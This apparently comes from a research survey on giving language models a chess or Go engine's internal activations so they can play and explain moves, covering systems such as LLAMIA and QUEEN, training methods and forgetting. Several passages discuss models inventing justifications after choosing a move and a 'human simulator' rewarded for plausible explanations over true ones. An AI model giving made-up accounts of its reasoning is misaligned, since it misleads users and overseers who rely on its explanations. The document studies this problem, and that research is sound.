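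A third kind of failure is an unfaithful reason, made up after the move. Parfenova (2026), in *Do Chess Explanations Reflect Model Decisions?*, looked for signs of this in language models that choose their own moves. If an explanation gives the model's actual reasons for a move, it should help a reader work out which move the model chose. In tests on 200 endgame puzzles, the explanations did help, but mostly because they mentioned the move. Once Parfenova masked such hints, the explanations helped only slightly more than the board alone. Familiar endgame themes made a move easier to guess without reliably making it more likely to be correct.

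Newer models still make false claims. *Hallucinations on the Board* (2026) breaks comments into individual claims and reports that 22.0% of GPT-5.4's claims were wrong when it had no chess tools, compared with more than 40% for smaller open models. Access to an engine made the facts and verdicts much more accurate, but the comments still missed many of the ideas that experts mentioned. Other researchers have measured how much worse a language model performs when it receives only text and not the activations as well.

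## Giving a language model the engine's internal activations

In September and October 2026, two research groups published systems that use trained connecting layers to pass a Leela network's internal activations to a language model. *Exploring Collaboration Between a Language and a Non-Language Agent* (Harini, Singh and colleagues, 2026) presents LLAMIA, which predicts how people play, rates puzzles and comments on games. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) presents QUEEN, which chooses a move and explains it.

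| | LLAMIA | QUEEN |
|---|---|---|
| Leela network | BT4 | BT5 |
| Activations used | 1,024 numbers from the 14th of 15 layers | 1,024 numbers for each of the 64 squares, from every layer |
| Route into the language model | 32 extra tokens among the words | New layers between the model's own layers |
| Language model | Qwen3, with 4, 8 or 14 billion parameters | SmolLM3, with 3 billion parameters |
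| Main training | Rewards for good results on chess tasks | Imitation of explanations assembled by a search |
| Moves it explains | Moves that people played | The move it would play itself |

### How LLAMIA turns a position into 32 tokens

A language model represents every token of text as a long list of numbers. LLAMIA's connecting layers produce lists of the same length, so the model can process them alongside the words even though they don't stand for any word. For a position s, they compute

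z = H(G(s))

G(s) consists of 1,024 activations from the next-to-last layer of BT4, the network whose moves Lin and colleagues traced. H is a small three-layer network, and z is the set of 32 tokens. In the largest version, each token has 5,120 numbers, or 163,840 in all. These numbers can't contain more information about the position than the 1,024 they come from, but they put it in a form the language model can use. Some information may already be lost before this step, because BT4 computes 1,024 numbers for every square and the paper doesn't explain how LLAMIA reduces these to 1,024 for the whole board.

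The language model decides when to consult Leela. It then receives a text reply with candidate moves, probabilities and values, together with the 32 tokens. It can also make a move on its own copy of the board and ask again, so a response might consist of

(z₀, words, move, z₁, words)

where z₀ comes from the original position and z₁ from the position after the move. This partly gets around the problem that the activations for one position can't explain what a search discovered later in the line.

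Training has two stages. In the first, Harini and colleagues change only H. They take 5 million positions from Lichess and have the language model answer questions about them from the 32 tokens, for example which move Leela prefers. For a preferred move m, training reduces the average of

−log P(m | z, question)

This is 0.69 when the model gives the right move a probability of 0.5, and 0.11 when it gives 0.9. Without this stage, the later training was unstable for its first 40%.

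The second stage is reinforcement learning, which changes both H and the language model but leaves Leela's network as it was. The model makes eight attempts at each task, and each attempt earns a reward R. The advantage of an attempt is

A = (R − mean reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

If two attempts earn 1 and six earn 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so the good attempts have an advantage of 1.73 and the others of −0.58. For every word and move that the model wrote, training then tries to increase

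min(r × A, clip(r, 0.8, 1.28) × A)

where r is the new probability of that word divided by its old probability, and clip keeps r between 0.8 and 1.28. Once a word from a good attempt has become 28% more likely, making it likelier still brings no further benefit, which prevents sudden large changes. LLAMIA earns nothing for predicting the 32 tokens themselves, but training still adjusts H through the effect of the tokens on the words.

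The reward depends on the task. When LLAMIA predicts the move of a human player with a given rating, the reward is 1, 0.5 or 0.25 if the player's actual move is its first, second or third prediction. For puzzles, the reward depends on how close LLAMIA's estimates are to the difficulty rating and popularity score on Lichess. For comments, GPT-4o rates qualities such as relevance, completeness and fluency, using the engine's best lines as a reference. For comments on longer stretches of a game, the reward also includes BLEU-2, a version of BLEU limited to single words and word pairs.

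### Verbalization debt

To measure the value of the activations, Harini and colleagues trained a second version of LLAMIA that gets Leela's output only as text. It has the same language model, training data, rewards and instructions, and it can send Leela the same queries, but it receives no extra tokens. They call the difference in performance between the two versions verbalization debt. In the table, both versions have 14 billion parameters, and GPT-5.1 is a much larger general model that also received Leela's output as text.

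| Task | Measure | GPT-5.1 with Leela's text | Text-only twin | LLAMIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predict a player's move | Share of moves matched | 45% | 45% | 53% |
| Rank puzzles by difficulty | Rank correlation | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.71 |
| Rank puzzles by interest | Rank correlation | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.52 |
| Explain a move | BLEU-2 | 37.5 | 33.2 | 45.8 |
| Comment on a whole game | GPT-4o's rating, 0 to 1 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.75 |

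The gap is smallest for predicting moves, where a list of Leela's top moves already contains many of the moves people play. It is largest for puzzle interest, which Lichess users determine by voting puzzles up or down. A larger language model didn't help the twin much. On interest, LLAMIA with 4 billion parameters scored 0.38, while the twin with 14 billion scored 0.08.

The size of LLAMIA's lead over the twin is uncertain on some tasks because the paper's tables list different scores for LLAMIA. Its score for difficulty is 0.71 or 0.67, depending on the table, and its score for explaining moves is 45.8 or 50.3. For human moves in unusual situations, such as severe time pressure, its score is 49% in one place and 57% in another. The twin's scores are the same throughout, and LLAMIA leads in every version.

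Better text might reduce the debt. Harini and colleagues argue that interest depends on how Leela's probabilities and values vary across many moves, and that no text conveys this. But the tool they describe can print a probability and several values for each move, so text could convey at least some of it. The twin may have failed to learn from such lists. On commentary, it did worse than GPT-5.1, which had no chess training for the task, so it wasn't making the best use of text. The debt is what one language model lost with one kind of text summary, so it doesn't set a limit on what words or numbers can express.

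### Whether the gain comes from Leela

LLAMIA could have beaten its twin only because 32 extra tokens let a language model do more computation. Harini and colleagues tested this by changing what the tokens contain and retraining the model each time.

| What the model receives | Puzzle interest | Commentary |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing from any engine | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| 32 tokens from a network that encodes the board but doesn't play | 0.08 | 0.29 |
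| Leela's text only | 0.08 | 0.40 |
| Leela's text and tokens, with 8 of the 32 taken from random other examples | 0.38 | 0.63 |
| Leela's tokens only | 0.52 | 0.73 |
| Leela's text and tokens | 0.52 | 0.75 |

The board-encoding network is ChessCLIP, which learned to match chess games with text about them. Its tokens take up as much room as Leela's but gave almost no help with interest. This result and the losses from mixing in random tokens are good evidence that the content of Leela's activations matters. But the mixing experiment covers at most a quarter of the tokens, so it doesn't show that performance would fall all the way to the twin's level, which is what the paper suggests.

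LLAMIA also did better with stronger Leela networks. With an older network rated about 2000 without search, its commentary score was 0.52 instead of 0.75. But the networks also differ in design and size, so strength may not explain the whole difference.

A result from Harini and colleagues is hard to reconcile with the rest. They trained a small network, with about 700,000 parameters, directly on the same BT4 activations. Its predictions had a rank correlation of −0.07 with puzzle interest, slightly worse than guessing, and it matched only 14% of human moves. They conclude that these properties can't be read directly from Leela's activations. LLAMIA has far more parameters for combining the activations, but the experiments don't show what it extracts from them or how. The small network may also have been a poor test, since copying Leela's first choice should match far more than 14% of human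 moves.

LLAMIA also used Leela differently from the twin. GPT-4o sorted 500 responses per task by strategy. The twin adopted Leela's top recommendation in 62% to 76% of responses, depending on the task. When LLAMIA wrote commentary, its most common strategy, at 40%, was to play a different move on its board, consult Leela about the new position and compare the two. This is a way to investigate why one move is better than another, and LLAMIA was not specifically rewarded for it or instructed to do it.

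### Twelve players and a trial in Go

GPT-4o's ratings were both LLAMIA's training reward and its test, so a high score could partly reflect LLAMIA learning GPT-4o's biases as a rater. A study with human players provides a more independent check. Harini and colleagues recruited 14 university chess club members rated at least 1700 and kept the 12 who could usually tell human play from a program's.

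These players compared comments by LLAMIA and the text-only twin on 15 positions. They preferred LLAMIA's in 72% of 180 judgments and had no preference in 10%. On a five-point scale, they rated LLAMIA's comments 4.30 for accuracy and 4.20 for insight, and the twin's 3.20 and 2.50. Harini and colleagues say the two systems are comparable in factual accuracy and the real difference is in insight, but the 1.1-point gap in accuracy is also large.

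The players also used the comments to estimate who was winning. In simple positions, it made little difference which system wrote the comments. In complex ones, the correlation between the players' estimates and Stockfish's evaluation was 0.69 with LLAMIA's comments, 0.28 with the twin's and 0.15 with no comments. LLAMIA's comments evidently conveyed something about the position that the players couldn't see. But there were only five complex positions, and a comment can convey the right evaluation while giving the wrong reasons for it.

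The same players watched short extracts from games and tried to identify the program. They identified the twin in 72% of cases and LLAMIA in 39%. Each player judged only ten extracts, so the 39% could be a chance deviation from the 50% expected from guessing. Harini and colleagues say that LLAMIA achieved this without supervision from human moves, but its training included 500,000 positions where it was rewarded for predicting those moves.

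The LLAMIA team also connected Qwen3 to KataGo, using the activations for all 361 points of the Go board. The appendix shows that the system matched 48% of the moves of players ranked 5 kyu and 50% of those of 5-dan players, who are strong amateurs. The main text reports these two percentages as "48/50", which could be mistaken for a nearly perfect score. The system's text-only counterpart matched 36% and 39%, and a version of KataGo built to imitate players of a given rank matched 46% and 50%. The LLAMIA version had trained on only 8,000 positions, so the method seems to work for Go as well. But the trial tested only the prediction of human moves, and nobody has yet reported a system of this kind that explains Go positions.

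### QUEEN's connection to every square

QUEEN's language model can draw on all of Leela's layers while it writes. BT5 has one token per square, like the networks of Monroe and colleagues, and 16 new cross-attention layers link these tokens to the language model. Each new layer updates the language model's activations x according to

x + tanh(a) × C(x, e)

where e stands for the activations of all 64 squares at one depth of Leela's network. To compute C, the layer compares x with each square's activations, gives every square a weight, and adds up information from the squares in proportion to the weights. When the model writes about a knight on g5, it can therefore take information mainly from g5. The number a starts at zero, and tanh(0) is zero, so at first the new layers have no effect on the model's language. Training then gradually increases their influence.

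Bhaskar and colleagues first trained these layers on questions that a program could answer exactly. They kept Leela and the language model fixed, training only the new layers and new tokens for the 64 squares and 12 kinds of piece. They added the tokens partly because words like "bishop" have other meanings outside chess.

| Subject | Example | Accuracy on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| Present board | Which pieces are on the g-file? | 99.97% |
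| Present moves | Which pieces can give check? | 98.97% |
| Future board | Which pieces are on the fourth row after the bishop goes to h4? | 99.97% |
| Future moves | Which pieces attack or defend d5 after the pawn moves from e3 to e4? | 96.07% |

Questions about the future start with a sequence of one to eight moves, so the model has to work out the resulting position itself. The researchers trained the model on the four kinds of question in the order the table lists them, and kept including some questions from earlier stages so that it wouldn't forget how to answer them.

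These accuracies show that the language model can get reliable information about the board through the new layers. They are weaker evidence that it can access Leela's evaluations, because every answer follows from the position and the rules. None of the questions is about who is winning, which move Leela would choose, or why.

The researchers also tried a design closer to LLAMIA's, which turns Leela's activations into 64 tokens and places them before the text. It did about as well on the first three kinds of question but reached only 93.2% on future moves. It worked only when they also adjusted the language model. A design that inserted the activations into the language model's memory of earlier tokens did worse still, by 5 to 10 percentage points on questions about the board.

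*CHSM8* (Badanin, 2026) used cross-attention in the opposite direction, carrying text into a chess network so that users can request a style of play. Asking the finished network to castle queenside raised the share of games in which it did so from 13% to 94%. The largest improvement in the training on style requests came from passing on the activations for every token of the request instead of the single summary used in an earlier version. This suggests that QUEEN's separate activations for each square may be an advantage over LLAMIA's 1,024 numbers for the whole board. Nobody has compared the two systems on the same task, and Bhaskar and colleagues report that LLAMIA's models were not available when they tested theirs.

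### Learning explanations through search

After training on the board questions, the language model could describe positions but had never explained a move. Bhaskar and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol analyse 15,000 positions and kept the 8,602 analyses whose recommended move was legal and not a serious error. The language model learned the format from these analyses. It was then rated 1782 and still often recommended weak or illegal moves.

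They then improved it in seven rounds, each starting from about 400,000 positions taken from human games, puzzles and games against Stockfish. A round works as follows:

1. The model proposes three moves in a position. If Stockfish considers all three to be errors, its own best move replaces the worst of them.
2. The model explains each of the three positions that the moves lead to.
3. If any of these explanations recommends a mistake, the process moves to that position and starts again, because the model must get the later position right before it can use it to judge the earlier one. It gives up after five attempts.
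4. Otherwise a second language model, Qwen3.8-27B, combines the three explanations into one for the original position. Its instructions forbid it to add any analysis of its own.
5. Stockfish looks at the first point where the new expected line differs from the model's old one. The researchers discard the new explanation if its move there is illegal or worse.
6. The model trains on the explanations that remain.

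A mistake here is a move that lowers the expected score by at least 10 percentage points. The choice between the three moves follows the principle

best move = the move a that maximises −v(a)

where v(a) is the model's evaluation, from the opponent's side, of the position after a. If the three positions are worth −0.8, +0.1 and +0.6 pawns to the opponent, the best move is the one that leads to −0.8. The plan resembles AlphaZero's training, but here the network imitates written analysis as well as moves.

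The rating rose from 1782 to 2024, 2187, 2346 and 2539, dipped to 2434, and then reached 2559 and 2697. Stockfish took part in every round, supplying missing moves, rejecting bad lines and replacing the numerical evaluation in each combined explanation with its own. The experiments don't separate Stockfish's contribution from that of Leela's activations, so they don't show that the connecting layers alone produced the 915-point gain.

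Leela's activations were essential for a good start, however. When Bhaskar and colleagues repeated the early training with a written list of the pieces instead of the activations, the share of puzzles in which the model's first move wasn't a mistake fell from 73.9% to 9.7%. The share was 1.3% when Leela was connected but the model had no training on board questions. The comparison with the written list doesn't measure verbalization debt as Harini and colleagues define it, because the list contained the position but none of Leela's moves or scores.

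GPT-5.6 Sol was unnecessary. In another version, a program wrote the first set of explanations from templates, using the readable features of Stockfish's old evaluation. The program also included tempting errors a weak human player might make, with the moves that refute them. That version started at 2115 and reached 2497 after three rounds, compared with 2346 for the standard version at that point.

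### How well language models now play chess

Bhaskar and colleagues compared QUEEN with three general language models and with C1, the small model that learned from rewritten Stockfish solutions. Each system played 32 games against engines of known strength. The researchers adjusted the ratings to the Lichess scale, on which the median grandmaster is rated 2730 at blitz, a fast form of chess. They also tested the systems on 1,000 puzzles.

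| System | Rating | Puzzles without a mistake on the first move | Puzzles without a mistake in the whole expected line |
|---|---|---|---|
| QUEEN | 2697 | 91.6% | 68.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2201 | 82.5% | 66.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2071 | 81.9% | 65.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1822 | 53.5% | 35.6% |
| C1 | 514 | 43.2% | not tested |

QUEEN is clearly better at choosing a move, but its lead over Gemini in complete lines is only two points, which could easily be chance with 1,000 puzzles. The expected line matters for an explanation because it is supposed to show why the move works, and QUEEN's line contained a mistake in nearly a third of the puzzles.

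Thirty-two games give only a rough rating. Badanin puts the margin of error at about 70 points either way for 100 games, which would make it more than 120 for 32. In his own test, QUEEN played 200 games against a weakened Stockfish and was rated 2354, with a range from 2304 to 2420. This doesn't contradict the 2697, because Lichess uses a different scale. On Badanin's scale, the 270-million-parameter network from Ruoss and colleagues, which plays without writing anything, was rated 2505 and took 23 milliseconds per move, compared with about 35 seconds for QUEEN.

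In Badanin's tests, 6% to 11% of QUEEN's answers contained no move or an illegal one, and his program then had QUEEN choose from the legal moves. A student using QUEEN would sometimes get an explanation of a move that can't be played. C1, which lost all 32 of its games in the other test, drew 12 of its 1,000 games in Badanin's tests and won none, for a rating of about 1110.

General language models have improved quickly. In the spring of 2026, *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) reported no known language model that had reached competition level in chess by reasoning in words. By November there were several models newer than those in the QUEEN comparison. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) rates language models by their games against one another, on a scale where the weakest model has 0. Gemini 4 Carbon leads in chess with 1648, followed by GPT-6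 Astra with 1437, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5.2 both have 1315.

These numbers aren't on the Lichess scale, but a lead of 333 points means Gemini 4 Carbon should score about 87% against Gemini 3.1 Pro. If the same difference held on the QUEEN paper's scale, Gemini 4 Carbon would rate around 2530. That is a guess, since Gemini 4 Carbon hasn't played the same opponents, but it suggests that QUEEN's lead over general models has shrunk considerably. The improvement probably matters most after the opening, which is where *Game Arena* (2026) found the main differences between models from early 2026 when it used Stockfish to analyse their games.

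QUEEN also plays worse than Leela does without search, even though it has access to activations from all of Leela's layers. Bhaskar and colleagues attribute this gap to the difficulty of putting expert knowledge into language and call it a form of verbalization debt. Harini and colleagues measured a different gap, between LLAMIA and a twin that differs only in the activations, so the activations probably explain it. QUEEN and Leela differ in almost everything, including their training and how they output moves. QUEEN may play worse because language is a poor medium for chess knowledge, because its connecting layers lose information, or because it sometimes fails to write a legal move.

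### Good lines described with the wrong ideas

Bhaskar and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol rate the text of the explanations from 1 to 5 on structural coherence (the moves and variations), conceptual coherence (ideas such as forks and outposts), and fluency (the writing).

| System | Structural coherence | Conceptual coherence | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| QUEEN | 3.51 | 2.76 | 4.45 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.55 | 3.30 | 4.98 |
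| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.51 | 3.61 | 4.99 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.82 | 2.94 | 4.96 |
| C1 | 2.48 | 2.16 | 4.94 |

QUEEN discusses variations about as well as the best general models, but it is worse at describing them than GPT-5.6 Luna, even though it would easily beat Luna at chess. On the judge's scale, a 3 for conceptual coherence means serious errors that don't change the overall verdict, and a 2 means most of the ideas are wrong. The judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, also scored its own explanations and may have favoured them, but it placed Gemini and Luna above QUEEN too.

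Bhaskar and colleagues attribute the low score to how QUEEN learns. Repeated search teaches the model better moves, but can't teach it to name patterns that its training explanations never described. When the model invents a fork or an outpost, the error can survive when Qwen combines the explanations and enter the next round's training data. Stockfish checks the moves and evaluations but not the sentences, so nothing in the process removes such errors.

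An example in the paper's appendix shows the problem. QUEEN recommends a reasonable queen move to c2 and gives a sensible continuation, but it also says that Black's knight on f8 is still on its starting square, when Black's knights start on b8 and g8. The board questions had taught the model to locate pieces almost perfectly, and it located this knight correctly. Its mistake was about the knight's development, which neither the questions nor the Stockfish filter covered.

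QUEEN's errors are harder to notice than those of the older commentators, because its main line, like its recommended move, is usually sound. The paper concludes that QUEEN's coherence is comparable to that of the leading general models. That is fair for the variations but not for the concepts, which are the part a student would hope to apply in other games.

### Whose reasons the explanations give

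Bhaskar and colleagues also considered the possibility that QUEEN reads Leela's preferred move from the activations and then makes up a justification for it. They compared the two systems on 1,000 positions with at least five moves of nearly equal quality. QUEEN chose Leela's move in 46.2% of them and a different one in 53.8%, including 14.7% in which its move wasn't among Leela's top five.

QUEEN therefore doesn't simply copy Leela's move. But when the two choose different moves, QUEEN's explanation can't tell us why Leela chose its own. Someone who wants to know why Leela ranks one quiet move above another would often get an argument for a third. Even when they choose the same move, they may do so for different reasons.

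It is also uncertain whether QUEEN's explanations give its own reasons for choosing a move. The explanations it learned from are based on an actual choice, because the search compared three positions and picked the best. This makes them better in that respect than C1's training texts, whose author already knew the answer. But when QUEEN explains a new position, it normally writes the whole analysis in one pass, without examining the later positions separately. It may choose a move in some other way and then describe a comparison between three moves.

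Most of LLAMIA's comments are about moves that people chose, so Leela's reasons are rarely at issue. The training rewards comments that GPT-4o rates highly and, for longer commentary, those that share words with a human commentator's. GPT-4o is given Leela's best lines, which may help it catch false tactical claims, but not the considerations that led Leela to those lines. A true account of those considerations therefore gets no more reward than a merely plausible one. A system that predicted what a good commentator would say, like the human simulator in Christiano's proposal, could get the full reward.

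The controls show that Leela's activations improve LLAMIA's comments, but a comment can depend on the activations without describing what they represent. For example, LLAMIA might infer from the activations that a move is strong, then draw the reason from its knowledge of chess writing. A more direct test would be to change one concept in Leela's activations, as Karvonen did with single pieces, and see whether the explanation changes to match. Neither group reports such an experiment.

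## Keeping board and language connected during training

LLAMIA and QUEEN add language to an engine that has already learned to play. Christiano's proposal in *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes* starts instead with one system that has learned both Go and English. A commenter on the post asked in 2021 how training would form connections between the two skills rather than letting them atrophy.

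### The 2021 exchange

The commenter had earlier thought of giving Go positions and English sentences a shared code. One part of the system would compress positions into the code and reconstruct them, another would do the same for sentences, and some training on translating between positions and sentences would connect the two parts. Positions paired with text are scarce, but most of this training would not need them.

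By 2021 the commenter had predicted that such a system would fail on new kinds of question, unless they combined kinds it already knew. Its Go and English skills connect only at the highest level, through the finished summary of the position. Suppose the translation examples cover only who is ahead and which groups are weak. Answering a question about which stone breaks a ladder then requires details that the Go part handles internally and the English part has never had to use. The commenter thought the English part would have no way to discuss individual stones, which might otherwise get around the problem.

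In Christiano's first guess at a design, a Go network produces moves and a 19 by 19 grid of embeddings, with one list of numbers for each point on the board, rather than a single summary of the position. A transformer then writes the answer while attending to both the grid and the preceding text, so it can use the points along a ladder's path when answering a question about the ladder. Christiano didn't argue that this would prevent atrophy, but he hoped that researchers could adjust the design and training until the system answered some questions, and then see whether it generalized to others.

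The commenter thought that a transformer might still have a milder version of the problem. A person who hears a Go problem described in words can picture the stones and then study the picture with their usual skill. This takes extra time and depends on recurrence, where the output of one round of processing becomes the input to the next. Christiano's sketch has no such loop, because information passes from the Go network to the transformer but not back.

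QUEEN's connection to every square resembles Christiano's grid. LLAMIA has a form of recurrence, since it can play a move on its own board and query Leela again. Both show that researchers can connect a finished engine to language, but neither shows that the connection would last if the engine kept learning.

### How training for wins can break the connection

Suppose a joint network answers questions about Go well, and its developers then continue training it by self-play, with a reward that depends only on winning. The parameters used only for language don't affect this reward. If the training penalizes parameter size, as AlphaZero's does, the language parameters shrink at every step. At a rate of 0.001% per step, a parameter would keep 37% of its value after 100,000 steps and less than 1% after 500,000.

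Removing the penalty would not be enough, because the features that the language layers read can also move to different activations. For example, one activation might be 1 when a certain group is alive and 0 when it is dead, while another records something unrelated. Training could swap the two and adjust the playing layers to match. The network would choose the same moves, but the language layers would read the wrong activation. Real changes are more gradual, but a reward for winning does not prevent them.

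The network probably wouldn't lose the knowledge itself, since it must judge life and death to win at Go. But its version of a concept may drift from the human one, as may have happened with threats in AlphaZero.

### Remedies for forgetting

Researchers call it catastrophic forgetting when a network loses an old skill while learning a new one. Several remedies could protect the connection between board and language, but each has a drawback.

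| Remedy | Why it helps | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze the engine | The features that language relies on cannot move | The engine cannot improve or adapt to language |
| Replay old tasks | Errors on old questions continue to count | Old material takes up training time, and questions outside it may get no protection |
| Mix games and text | Neither skill goes unused for long | The network may learn both skills without connecting them |
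| Reward answers that need the board | A broken connection lowers the reward | Someone must know the correct answers |

Harini and colleagues froze Leela's network throughout LLAMIA's training. At first they also froze the language model so that it wouldn't forget language. QUEEN's developers froze both the engine and the language model in the first stage. For the later stages, *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* lists learning rates, which control how much each training step changes the parameters, for the connecting layers, the language model and the new tokens. It lists none for the engine, so the engine almost certainly stayed frozen.

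Freezing the engine only avoids the commenter's problem. KataGo, for example, is still in training, and connecting layers fitted to one version may be inaccurate for the next. Developers could retrain the layers on questions with known answers, but such answers may not exist for the engine's newest knowledge.

Training the language model could also have weakened QUEEN's connection between board and language. Its nearly perfect accuracy on board questions was measured at the end of the first stage, before the language model trained on more than a million explanations, and the researchers don't report testing it on those questions again. Its rise in playing strength suggests that it could still read the board, but a model can choose a good move and describe the pieces wrongly.

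QUEEN's developers used replay within the first stage, mixing earlier kinds of questions into later training. When they introduced questions about present moves, 10% of the training questions were still about the present board. In the last part of the stage, 20% were of the three earlier kinds. The model kept its accuracy on the old questions, but it is unclear how much replay helped because there was no comparison run without it.

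Forgetting also seems to depend on how far training moves a model from its starting point. *RL's Razor* (2025) compares reinforcement learning with supervised training, in which a model learns to reproduce given answers. Reinforcement learning caused less forgetting at similar performance on the new task. The best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence between the original and retrained models on the new task. One common form is

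KL = Σ p(y) × log(p(y) / q(y))

where p(y) is the original model's probability for output y and q(y) is the retrained model's. If the original gives two answers 50% each, a shift to 60% and 40% has a divergence of 0.02, and a shift to 90% and 10% has a divergence of 0.51.

*Retaining by Doing* (2025) also reports less forgetting with reinforcement learning, but it found a correlation of only 0.52 between divergence and forgetting, so divergence would account for about a quarter of the variation in forgetting. In both studies, supervised training caused less forgetting when its examples came from a model trained by reinforcement learning.

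These studies concern retraining models that are already capable. Long self-play has to change a player's moves a great deal, so it can't keep the divergence from the original model small. Developers could instead penalize changes in the model's answers to questions about the board, but this would also preserve mistakes that a stronger player should correct.

Rewarding correct answers avoids that difficulty. A simple version is

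reward = game result + λ × share of answers correct

where λ sets how much the answers count. But the network might develop one set of features for playing and another for answering. It can count the stones in a group, for instance, without using anything it knows about strategy. Questions that require skill at the game, such as which of two groups would win a race to capture the other, make shared features more useful but don't guarantee them. And if the judges can't check the answers, the reward may produce a human simulator.

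### ChessGPT and ChessCLIP

*ChessGPT* (Feng, Luo and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to train on games and language together. The team's collection included 17.5 million online games, 3 million games between engines, about 8,000 chess books and 245,000 annotated games. They treated everything as text and trained a general language model with about 3 billion parameters, ChessGPT-Base, to predict it. They then trained this model on conversations and instructions to produce ChessGPT-Chat.

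The first step taught the model to follow a game. In one test, the model received the moves so far and the starting square of the next move, and had to name a legal destination square. The original language model succeeded in 23% to 52% of cases, depending on the set of games, while ChessGPT-Base succeeded in 93% to 99.5%.

The model lost some of this ability during the conversation training. On long artificial games, accuracy fell from 92.8% to 85.1%. When the model had to write out the whole board after a long real game, the similarity to the correct answer fell from 95.4% to 82.7%. Feng and colleagues suggest a possible trade-off between language and tracking the board. The training included 410,000 conversations about chess, so talking about the game was apparently not enough to preserve the skill. But the losses on short games were small, and the chat model became better at matching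 openings to their names.

Learning both chess and language skills also didn't connect them closely. Given four options, ChessGPT-Base matched a game to its annotation only 38.8% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The player ratings written at the top of a game had little effect on its moves. On a scale where random moves score about 50, its moves scored 59.4 with ratings of 700–1000 and 59.8 with ratings of 2700–3000.

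ChessCLIP, the other model in the study, was trained directly on pairs of positions and comments. One network summarizes the position and the latest move as a list of numbers, and another does the same for the comment. Training makes the two lists similar when the comment belongs to the position and dissimilar when it doesn't. ChessCLIP chose the right comment in 63.6% of cases, far more often than ChessGPT.

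But ChessCLIP found only 2.9% of checkmates in one move. It connects board and language only at the level of finished summaries, so the 2021 commenter would have predicted this failure on a different kind of task. Feng and colleagues instead attribute it to how few of the annotations concerned such checkmates. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

### Rewarding chess moves in a language model

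*Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested whether reinforcement learning could teach chess to general language models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Given a position from a Lichess puzzle, the models reasoned in words and then chose a move. In one version, only the correct move earned a reward. In another, the 270-million-parameter network from Ruoss and colleagues estimated the chance of winning after the move, so a reasonable second choice earned partial credit.

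Partial credit generally worked better, but every model levelled off at 25% to 30% of puzzles. Chess programs rated 1800 solve about 66%. Two of the models trained on 1,000 examples of reasoning by OpenAI's o3 before the reinforcement learning. This made their analyses more thorough, but they didn't level off any higher.

Given a position and one to five moves, none of the original models ever wrote down the resulting position correctly. When asked to choose the better of two moves, none did much better than guessing. Hwang and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning could not make up for the models' lack of chess knowledge. Because the models started with almost no connection between board and language, the experiment shows that rewarding moves may fail to create one, but it doesn't test whether doing so would destroy an existing one.

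The researchers also gave a separate reward for answering in English. They don't report a run without it, but a reward for moves alone does nothing to keep a model's reasoning readable. They warn of a similar risk with ChessLLM, a language model rated 1788 after training on 20 billion tokens of chess games, because heavy training on chess notation can make a model write fragments of notation instead of sentences.

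### A Go player that kept its general abilities

In *Mixing Expert Knowledge*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) trained two general language models on Go knowledge before using reinforcement learning to improve the models' choice of moves. KataGo analysed 10 million positions from games by professionals and top amateurs, and a program turned each analysis into text with candidate moves, continuations, a recommendation and a chance of winning. The training data combined these texts with 100,000 Go comments and long examples of reasoning about mathematics, programming and other subjects. The researchers call the result LoGos.

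During reinforcement learning, KataGo's top move earns a reward of up to 1, its second and third choices up to 0.8, and the rest of its top ten up to 0.6. The model also has to state its chance of winning, and an error e in that number costs

0.1 × 10e / (1 + 10e)

An estimate that is 10 percentage points off therefore lowers the reward for the top move from 1 to 0.95. Training also penalizes KL divergence from a reference model.

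The larger LoGos model, with 32 billion parameters, chose one of KataGo's candidate moves in 88.6% of test positions. A version of KataGo that imitates players ranked 9-dan, the level of top amateurs and professionals, did so in 87.8%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a general model from 2025, in 34.3%. Ma and colleagues conclude that LoGos plays at a professional level, but the test is lenient, since a network that imitates beginners scored 67.4%.

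To test whether learning Go displaced other abilities, the researchers varied the amount of Go data and kept the amount of reasoning data constant. The scores are percentages on three mathematics tests and GPQA Diamond, a test of scientific knowledge.

| Test | No Go data | 4 million Go examples | 10 million Go examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 97.0 | 97.4 | 97.4 |
| AIME | 73.2 | 67.9 | 72.9 |
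| OmniMath | 65.0 | 66.3 | 66.3 |
| GPQA Diamond | 61.9 | 59.6 | 60.6 |

The Go data did little harm, apart from a dip on AIME. These scores were measured before reinforcement learning, but the finished model still reached 96.5% on MATH and 63.6% on GPQA Diamond. Its AIME score was only 56.7%, which could reflect some forgetting or a difference in how the researchers ran the test.

However, a model can keep its general abilities and still describe the board badly. Strong amateurs judged 226 of LoGos's responses and approved of the move in 218. Of those 218, 121 had a correct explanation, 60 an ambiguous one and 37 a wrong one. The reward in reinforcement learning covered the move, the estimated chance of winning and the format, but not the explanation. The researchers didn't judge the explanations before reinforcement learning, so nobody knows whether that stage made them better or worse.

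Another result suggests that the form of the training data matters. When the researchers replaced KataGo's written analyses with bare moves, the smaller model stayed below 50% after reinforcement learning, compared with 88% for the standard version. The model may have been unable to use what it learned from bare moves when reasoning in words, but the bare moves also contained less information about Go.

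LoGos also became less accurate as games grew longer, because it had to work out the position from the list of moves. Adding a 19 by 19 table of the stones largely removed this problem, even after 200 moves. The table contains stones rather than an engine's activations, but the result supports Christiano's idea of giving the language model access to every point on the board.

### An experiment on atrophy

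None of these studies follows the connection between board and language while a joint player improves through self-play. An experiment could do so as follows, perhaps on a small Go board to save computation:

1. Train one network to play and to answer questions about the board, and stop well before it reaches its full strength.
2. Choose a fixed set of test positions and questions, such as whether a group is alive or which stone breaks a ladder. Take the correct answers from the rules or from a much stronger engine.
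3. Continue training by self-play with a reward only for winning, and save a copy of the network after every gain of 100 Elo points.
4. Give each copy the same questions, and check separately whether it plays the test positions correctly.
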